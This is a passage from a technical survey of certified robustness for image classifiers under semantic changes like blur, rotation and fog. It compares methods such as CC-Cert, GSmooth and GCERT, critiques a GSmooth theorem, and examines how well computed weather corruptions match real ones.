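| Textures, colour | 29.9% | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Aircraft, background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

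The prompts usually, but not always, describe the change better than a pixel blend does. For aircraft seen from different angles, the difference is still about 27 points. The tests on existing pictures also favour the method somewhat, because Yang and colleagues ordered the pictures partly by CLIP's own similarity scores. They caution against treating the certificates as guarantees for arbitrary real changes or for safety-critical uses.

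### Sampling the real transformation

When a program can compute an image change, another option is to run the program with random parameters and count how often the classifier fails. This needs no learned model, but it is slow. Showing with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one parameter in 10,000 changes the label requires testing about 69,000 random parameters without a failure.

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, try to use fewer samples by also taking into account how close each one comes to failing. Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities for the original picture, and let Z be the largest change in any class probability after a random transformation. The label can't change while Z is below d. For every positive number t,

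P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)]/e^(td).

This is the Chernoff–Cramér bound. If Z usually stays far below d, a suitable t makes the right-hand side very small.

The average E[e^(tZ)] is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it from 200 random transformations, trying 500 values of t and keeping the smallest bound. It repeats this 30 times and divides the largest of the 30 bounds by 0.9 as a safety margin. It certifies a picture if the result is below a chosen threshold. The table shows results for 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at a threshold of one in 10,000. The "tested" columns give the share of pictures that the network labelled correctly at every point on a grid of parameters. Noise training means training on randomly transformed pictures, as in smoothing.

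| Change | Ordinary training, tested | Ordinary training, certified | Noise training, tested | Noise training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 65.0% | 61.8% |
| Rotation, ±10° | 73.4% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 67.4% |
| Translation, up to 20% | 40.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 25.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 12.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% | 57.8% |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

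Pautov and colleagues also report certified accuracy at a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, which is remarkable for 6,000 samples per picture. This result depends on an assumption in their theorem that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean. Suppose d is 0.3, and Z is 0.5 for one parameter in 10,000 and 0.1 for the rest. There is a 55% chance that the 6,000 samples include no bad parameters. The algorithm would then choose the largest t and return a bound of practically zero, although the true probability of failure is 10⁻⁴. The theorem doesn't apply here because the standard deviation is about 100 times the mean, but this can't be detected from samples that include no bad parameters.

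One result suggests that this problem occurs in practice. With ordinary training, 10.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were certified at 10⁻¹⁰ for scaling combined with brightness changes, but only 10.2% passed the grid test. If both tests used the same pictures, the network failed at a grid point on at least one certified picture.

Even a correct bound applies only to randomly drawn parameters. An attacker who can choose the parameter needs only one that works, however rare, and Pautov and colleagues leave this worst case to future work. For changes that nobody chooses, such as blur from a badly focused camera, the average may be more useful than the worst case, provided the random parameters resemble those that occur in practice.

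When they rotated MNIST digits by up to 50° in either direction, a network with ordinary training labelled only 18.8% of the digits correctly at every tested angle. This is hard to reconcile with GCERT's average tolerance of 72.3° for a network that had not trained on rotated digits. The networks differ, and GCERT's figure may cover only one direction of rotation. GCERT's generated digits may also differ from truly rotated ones.

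### Choosing between these methods and smoothing

| Method | Guarantee | Changes covered at once | Largest test | Learned model of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on a latent code | Worst case, 99.9% confidence | A ball of codes with up to about 500 entries | CIFAR-10 and photographed scenes | Generator |
| GSmooth | Worst case, high confidence if M* is correct | A few parameters | 32 × 32 pixels | Surrogate network |
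| ApproxLine | Worst case or exact share, no sampling | One line | 64 × 64 pixels, about 99,000 neurons | Generator |
| GCERT | Worst case or exact share, no sampling | One line | 256 × 128 pixels | Specially trained generator |
| Abstraction and refinement | Worst case, no sampling | A ball of codes | CIFAR-10 | Generator |
| Two text prompts | Exact switching points | One angle | CLIP | CLIP's own embeddings |
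| CC-Cert | Random parameters only, under an assumption | Any number of parameters | CIFAR-10 | None |

Smoothing's small chance of error, which Yuan and colleagues criticize, can be reduced with little loss of certifiable radius. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Avoiding noise is a bigger advantage than avoiding this chance of error, because the deployed classifier can run once per image and keep its ordinary accuracy.

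Smoothing is better suited to large classifiers. Li and colleagues could apply it to ImageNet because it treats the network as a black box, whereas ApproxLine and similar verifiers must analyze every layer. Yang and colleagues can handle a large model only because they apply the change after the image network has run, so their proof doesn't cover how that network responds to a changed picture.

Lines also cover few combinations of edits. If GCERT certifies a face for ageing and, separately, for a turn of the head, those certificates don't cover an older face that is also turned. Two edits together form a surface, which a network can split into far more pieces than a line. Smoothing can handle many parameters in a single vote, although adding noise to all of them makes the images harder to recognise.

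CC-Cert is the only one of these methods that works directly with the real transformation. Yang and colleagues' certificate is the furthest removed from it, because the model under test also defines the change. If CLIP misrepresents what a triangular gyoza looks like, the mistake affects both the path and the classifier, so the certificate can't reveal it. With a separate generator, a person can at least inspect the generated image.

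## How far a certificate for the learned model holds for the real transformation

A certificate obtained through a learned model covers the images that model produces, and these differ from real images because of two gaps. A network that imitates a fog program doesn't reproduce the program's output exactly, and the program's output differs from a photograph of a foggy street. Hao and colleagues address the first gap with a theorem about the network's error. For the second, we have only measurements, because real fog has no mathematical definition on which to base a proof.

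### GSmooth's theorem on the surrogate's error

Let y(ξ) be the picture that the surrogate makes from x with parameter ξ, and w(ξ) the picture that the real transformation makes. Theorem 3 in the GSmooth paper assumes that the two are always less than ε apart in ℓ2 distance. It concludes that the certified radius for the real transformation is greater than

R(1 − Aε),

where R is the radius for the surrogate. The constant A depends on the derivatives of the surrogate's layers but not on the classifier. With A = 2 and ε = 0.05, for example, every certified radius would shrink by at most 10%.

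Hao and colleagues state that the effect of the surrogate's error is negligible in practice, and that their certified accuracies include the correction from this theorem. They report neither ε nor A for any transformation, so readers cannot recompute the correction.

The proof compares how fast h(y), the smoothed score of the winning class on the image y, changes under the learned model and under the real transformation. As ξ grows, M* limits how fast h(y(ξ)) can change under the learned model, and this limit gives the radius R. If h(w(ξ)) changed at nearly the same rate, the real transformation would have nearly the same radius.

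By the mean value theorem, h(y) − h(w) equals (y − w)·∇h(m) for some image m between y and w. The product rule gives two terms for its derivative with respect to ξ, which a prime denotes here:

(y′ − w′)·∇h(m) + (y − w)·(∇h(m))′.

The theorem's assumption makes y − w small, which keeps the second term small, but it does not limit y′ − w′. The printed proof contains only the second term, so it bounds a difference in derivatives using only the closeness of the images.

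To bound the second term, Hao and colleagues rewrite derivatives of the base classifier as derivatives with respect to the noise, then use integration by parts to move them onto the noise density. The classifier can therefore jump from one label to another without affecting A. This step also contains a smaller error. The term has two derivatives, but the last line of the proof has only one derivative of the log density. Moving both would introduce second derivatives of the density, so A should also depend on the noise levels.

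The proof leaves the step from rates to radii implicit. Presumably the limit on the rate grows from M* to M* + Bε for some constant B. The radius is then multiplied by M*/(M* + Bε), which is at least 1 − (B/M*)ε, so A would be B/M*.

### Close images can change at different rates

The theorem is false as stated because the term is missing. The counterexample below and the conditions in the next two subsections are not from the paper, but they use only its definitions and can be checked by hand.

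Suppose the surrogate adds a multiple of a fixed pattern a to the picture, so y(ξ) = x + ξa. This change has a composition rule, and F₂ and H can simply return their inputs. Let the real change be

w(ξ) = x + ξa + 0.99ε·sin(ωξ)·v,

where v is a second pattern perpendicular to a, and both patterns have length 1. The two images are always less than ε apart, and both equal x when ξ is zero. The base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to v, and x lies at a distance of ε/2 from it.

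With σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the winning class gets Φ(0.005/0.1), or 52%, of the vote. M* is 1/0.25 = 4, so the certified radius is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The real change moves the image across the boundary once 0.0099·sin(ωξ) exceeds 0.005, at ωξ ≈ 0.53. If ω = 10,000, the prediction flips at ξ = 0.000053, less than 1/200 of the certified radius.

Increasing ω moves this point as close to zero as we like without changing the surrogate, ε or A. The theorem's bound could then hold only if Aε were about 1 or more, in which case it would guarantee nothing. The same construction works for every smaller ε, so no fixed A can be correct.

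Real blur doesn't oscillate like this, but programs can produce jumps. Pixelation changes abruptly when the block size increases by a whole pixel. A blur program that builds its disc from whole pixels also produces a jump whenever the disc grows to include another pixel. At these jumps, w′ doesn't exist. A continuous surrogate can't reproduce a jump, so its error ε must be at least half the distance between the images just before and just after it.

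A proportional loss of radius does follow from a stronger assumption. If F₂ is linear with Lipschitz constant L, and y′ and w′ differ by at most ε′, then M* rises by at most Lε′/σ₂. The earlier worked example had M* = 5, σ₂ = 0.1 and a radius of 0.256. With L = 1 and ε′ = 0.05, M* rises to at most 5.5 and the radius falls no lower than 0.233. However, GSmooth's training loss compares only images, so a low loss is no evidence that ε′ is small.

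### Adding the errors

If we know only that the images are close, we can still prove a radius, but the surrogate's error reduces it by a fixed amount rather than a fixed share. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of F₂, which need not be linear. Two images ε apart have inner codes at most Lε apart, which is a shift of at most Lε/σ₂ standard deviations of the augmented noise.

Now follow the inner code from the original picture x to the real changed picture w(ξ). The surrogate should return x at parameter zero, but its output y(0) may be up to ε away, which costs Lε/σ₂. Going from y(0) to y(ξ) costs at most M*‖ξ‖, as in GSmooth's own certificate. Going from y(ξ) to the real picture w(ξ) costs another Lε/σ₂. The prediction is therefore safe if

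M*‖ξ‖ + 2Lε/σ₂ < ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here M* must be a true upper bound, which GSmooth's search does not guarantee. Computing pA and pB on y(0) instead of x removes one of the two error terms.

The table shows the resulting radius for M* = 5, σ₂ = 0.1, L = 1 and pB = 1 − pA.

| pA | No surrogate error | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.168 | 0.128 | none |
| 90% | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.056 |
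| 99% | 0.465 | 0.425 | 0.265 |
| 99.9% | 0.618 | 0.578 | 0.418 |

An error of 0.05 reduces the certified radius by 0.2 in every row. A picture with a nearly unanimous vote keeps most of its radius, but one with a pA below 84% loses all of it. A proportional correction like the one in Theorem 3 understates the loss for the pictures with the smallest margins.

An ε of 0.05 is a demanding target. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows an error of 0.0009 per value, about a quarter of the step between neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file. Rounding a picture to 256 levels produces an ℓ2 error of about 0.063, just under the 0.064 at which the certificate vanishes when pA = 90%. A surrogate whose average absolute error is 1% of the pixel range would look excellent to the eye, but its ℓ2 error would be at least 0.55.

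More augmented noise would raise the largest tolerable ε if the votes stayed the same. Hao and colleagues used values of σ₂ between 0.1 and 0.4, and at 0.4 the largest tolerable ε would rise to 0.26. A smaller L has the same effect, since only the ratio L/σ₂ matters. F₂ has just a few layers, so multiplying their norms should give a usable bound on L if none of them normalises its input.

The condition is pessimistic because it assumes the surrogate's error moves the inner code in the direction most harmful to the classifier. GSmooth's published accuracies may well be right for the real blurs, but Theorem 3 doesn't prove this, and the additive condition can prove it only if the surrogate is extremely accurate.

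### Using the program's own images

When a program computes the real change, there is a way to remove the surrogate's error from the certificate altogether. GSmooth's vote on a picture depends only on the picture's inner code, whatever produced the picture. We can therefore encode the program's image w(ξ) and compute

r(ξ) = F₂(w(ξ)) − F₂(x) − A₁ξ.

This is the r(ξ) from the earlier check that avoids M*, with the program's image in place of the surrogate's and x in place of y(0). As in that check, the combined shift, measured in standard deviations, of ξ in the parameter noise and r(ξ) in the augmented noise must stay below ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

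This condition doesn't involve ε or a derivative. A poor surrogate may make r(ξ) large and the certified radius small, but it can't make the certificate wrong.

For pixelation, checking each possible block size covers every case. For a blur, we would also have to bound how much the program's image changes between two neighbouring values of ξ. This is fairly easy for defocus blur. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no pixel can change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the disc's weights. Multiplying the resulting bound on image distance by L bounds how far the inner code moves, without any analysis of the U-Net.

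This check would make Theorem 3 unnecessary for pixelation and the three non-resolvable blurs in GSmooth's tests. It can't be done for real snow or fog, because no program produces the true image for a given ξ.

### Average error and worst-case error

The ε in these conditions has to hold for the particular picture and for every ξ that the certificate covers. Training and testing usually give an average error instead. Hao and colleagues minimise the average absolute error over random pictures and parameters, and Wong and Kolter report errors averaged over a test set.

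Wong and Kolter report the approximation error as an average over all pixels, but their appendix defines it as a squared ℓ2 norm, which makes the figures easy to misread. They mention the averaging in a note beside the reconstruction error and say it is for consistency with the other measures. If the 0.005 for CIFAR-10 were a total, it would correspond to a distance of only 0.07. It would also be some 350 times smaller than the total reconstruction error, which is 1.8, or 0.00057 per pixel value. That isn't plausible for the same generator and nearly the same codes.

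The error of 0.005 is a mean squared error per pixel value. Over 3,072 values, it gives a squared distance of 15.4 and an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9. This is a distance between pictures and is unrelated to the latent radius of 3.9 in the same experiments. For the lighting pictures, which have about 70,000 values, an error of 0.006 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 20.

Pixel certificates are too small to cover a gap of this size. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to three Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions along with their weights. Their mean certified ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10 are 0.46, 0.75 and 1.18. Other networks are more robust, but randomized smoothing limits the radius for any network. With noise of standard deviation σ = 1, the certified radius is only 3.8 even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label. With σ = 2, the noise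 is twice as large as the whole pixel range, and a radius of 3.9 requires 97.5% of the copies to get the same label.

Computing the votes also takes a lot of GPU time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours.

An average also does not show how the errors are distributed. A generator with a mean squared error of 0.005 could err by 0.005 on every picture, or by 0.001 on nine pictures in ten and by 0.041 on the tenth, which would then be 11 away from its closest match. If the pictures with the larger error all showed frost, the learned set would model most corruptions well but frost poorly. Reporting the error for each corruption separately, together with the largest error found, would reveal this.

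An error of 3.9 may not usually mislead a classifier. At the two lower noise levels, Wong and Kolter's smoothed classifiers were right on more than 92% of the pictures that the corruption programs had altered. A generator's errors are probably smooth and may hardly change a classifier's output. But no available proof rules out errors that do mislead the classifier.

### What held-out pairs can establish

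Pairs of original and changed pictures not used in training can give a statistical limit on how often the learned set misses a real change. A pair counts as a miss if the set contains no picture within a chosen tolerance e of the real changed one. If the true share of misses were p, the chance of seeing none in n independent pairs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. After 3,000 pairs without a miss, we can say with 95% confidence that the learned set misses at most about 0.1% of such changes. With three misses, the limit would be about 0.26%.

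Wong and Kolter's choice of radius gives a guarantee of this kind, although they don't present it as one. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with all their corrupted versions, and took the radius to be the largest distance at which the encoder placed any of them. By the same formula, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of new pictures have a corrupted version whose code falls outside the ball. This treats the 1,000 pictures as independent, but not the 12,000 pairs, because the 12 pairs from each picture share the same original.

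For the lighting experiment, they held out 25 scenes. The corresponding limit is 11%, even though each scene came with 25 photographs. Adding more scenes would improve this limit, but photographing the same scenes under more lighting conditions would hardly change it.

The general technique is conformal calibration, in which a threshold set on held-out examples limits how often new examples from the same source will exceed it. *RRISE* applies this technique to smoothing itself. A network predicts the outcome of the vote, and one round of calibration turns the predictions into radii that are valid with high probability.

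However, limiting how many codes fall outside the ball doesn't limit how many images are wrong, because a code inside the ball can still decode to a poor copy of the real change. A useful guarantee needs a tolerance e that applies to the image and is small enough for the classifier to withstand. At e = 3.9, many pairs would pass, but no pixel certificate covers a distance that large. At e = 0.05, which is smaller than the effect of rounding, probably every pair would fail.

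The guarantee also applies only to changes drawn from the same source as the test pairs. If the pairs come from one city and one camera, the 0.1% limit does not apply to another city. An attacker who can choose the change may look for the one in a thousand that the learned set leaves out. The overall guarantee is statistical because the certificate covers the worst case only inside the learned set, and the limit on what lies outside it is statistical.

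A simpler experiment would achieve part of this without a learned model. One could show the classifier the 3,000 changed pictures and count its mistakes. If it made none, the same 0.1% would apply to its failures. The learned set adds protection against someone who picks the worst change within it. Its coverage also has to be measured only once, because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

Suitable pairs are scarce for weather. *FogDrive* (2026) points out that real fog comes with changes in lighting, traffic and scenery, and usually without a matching clear picture. Researchers can record its severity but can't choose it. The paper instead offers simulated driving scenes, each in a clear version and three densities of fog, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Because the four versions match exactly, they would be excellent for measuring how well a network imitates simulated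 fog, though they can't show how far simulated fog is from real fog.

### Computed weather and real weather

Wong and Kolter's generator learned snow, frost and fog from a standard benchmark's programs, so even a perfect copy would reproduce only simulated weather. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes how the designers of such benchmarks set severity levels through each program's parameters and apply them uniformly to all images, which favours controlled variation over physical accuracy.

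Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the benchmark's computed corruptions with real ones. They tested networks that assign a category, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. All the networks had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The researchers scored each network on Cityscapes pictures with 15 computed corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, which contains real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across networks.

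| Computed change | Real photographs | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Networks that do well on computed snow tend to do well on real snow, although the researchers note that the two look different to a person. Performance on computed fog is a poor predictor of performance on real fog. Computed frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the scene, predicts performance on real fog considerably better. The fog program evidently leaves out much of what makes real fog hard for these networks.

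Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that computed corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, but warn that this varies by corruption type. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) goes further and concludes that researchers need not photograph such conditions. For ranking networks, that conclusion is defensible given the average and the result for snow, but not given the result for fog.

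A high correlation between networks' scores in computed snow and real snow doesn't show that a certificate holds for real snow, because correlation compares rankings and ignores the level of the scores. If every network scored half as much in real snow as in computed snow, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but a certified accuracy for computed snow would be far too high for real snow. The comparison also doesn't use the same scene with and without snow, so it can't show whether a learned set contains the real picture.

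None of the 15 programs simulates rain. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for simulating rain draw streaks and sometimes fog, but leave out wet roads, reflections and puddles. It cites earlier findings that cloud cover and puddles harm the labelling of street scenes more than streaks do. A surrogate trained on streaks alone could therefore match its program exactly and still omit the effects that do more harm.

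Tijink and colleagues' own method, CascadeRS, uses estimates of depth and the ground area to add reflections, then puddles, fog and rain streaks. In a survey of 77 people, 61% of the ratings for its pictures were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of realism. TPSeNCE, a GAN that also produces wet surfaces, got 60%, but only after they discarded its pictures with misplaced effects. Photographs of real rain scored highest.

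By some measures, edited pictures of bad weather are already as realistic as photographs. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of vision-language models accepted 93.3% of real rain photographs as showing rain, and the same share of pictures to which the image editor Qwen had added rain. For snow, it accepted 92.5% of edited pictures and 91.7% of real ones. A second test, which compared the pictures' embeddings, still found a gap between edited and real weather. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the edited pictures started as clear-day scenes, which differ from scenes photographed in bad weather in more than the rain or snow.

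Convincing pictures are still weak evidence that a certificate holds for the real transformation. An editing model can add believable snow to a street but never produce the pattern of snow that hides a particular sign. The jury would accept all of the model's pictures, but the learned set would lack the one in which snow hides the sign.

### Guarantees relative to a stated model

One can defend these certificates without claiming that the learned model matches the real transformation. Every robustness certificate holds only for a stated set of changes. The usual certificate covers a ball of small pixel changes, and real attackers have no reason to stay inside it. Wong and Kolter note that established guidelines for evaluating defences require the allowed changes to be stated precisely. A learned set meets this requirement because a generator's weights and a radius define it completely. Wong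 and Kolter published their weights, so another group can attack or certify a different classifier on the same set.

Stating the certificate for the learned set also makes it possible to distinguish an error in the set from an error in the theorem. If somebody photographs a foggy street that the learned set doesn't contain, the theorem about the classifier is still true, but the set needs improvement. With an informal claim of robustness to fog, it would be unclear what had failed.

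It is harder to check whether an image belongs to a learned set than whether it lies in a pixel ball. A direct calculation shows whether two images are within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, but checking membership in a learned set requires a search through the latent space, which may miss the right code. The phrase "certified against fog" also suggests much more than a pixel radius does, and readers are unlikely to realize that the certificate covers only the fog the learned model can produce.

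Training adds another risk, because GSmooth trains its base classifier on pictures that have passed through the surrogate, and Wong and Kolter train theirs on pictures made by the generator. If the learned model leaves faint traces in its output, the classifier could rely on those traces, and the vote would then produce a larger majority on the model's pictures than on real ones. Accuracy on pictures from the original program is a partial check, because it would reveal a large effect but not a rare one.

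For some weather, physics offers a model that is easier to state and check. *FogDrive* computes fog in its camera images from Koschmieder's law, under which the light from an object fades exponentially with distance and the brightness of the fog replaces it. If J is the clear value of a pixel, d its distance from the camera, b the brightness of the fog and β its density, the foggy value is

J·e^(−βd) + b(1 − e^(−βd)).

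Applying this fog model with density β₁ and then with β₂ gives the same result as applying it once with β₁ + β₂, provided d and b stay the same, so it is a resolvable transformation. Visibility is inversely proportional to density, so combining two equally dense fogs that each have a visibility of 100 metres gives a visibility of 50 metres. Density can't be negative, but the one-sided noise that Li and colleagues used for Gaussian blur would suit it. The resulting certificate would need no surrogate and would cover fog down to a given visibility in metres, which a meteorologist can measure. Yuan and colleagues' certificates for fog instead use a learned strength between 0 and 1.

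To add its own fog, the deployed system would need the distance to the point shown in each pixel. A laser scanner could supply these distances in principle. If the system estimated them from the camera picture, the estimates would probably change as the fog thickened, so the composition rule would no longer hold exactly. The formula also assumes that the fog has the same density and brightness everywhere, but real fog is often patchy.
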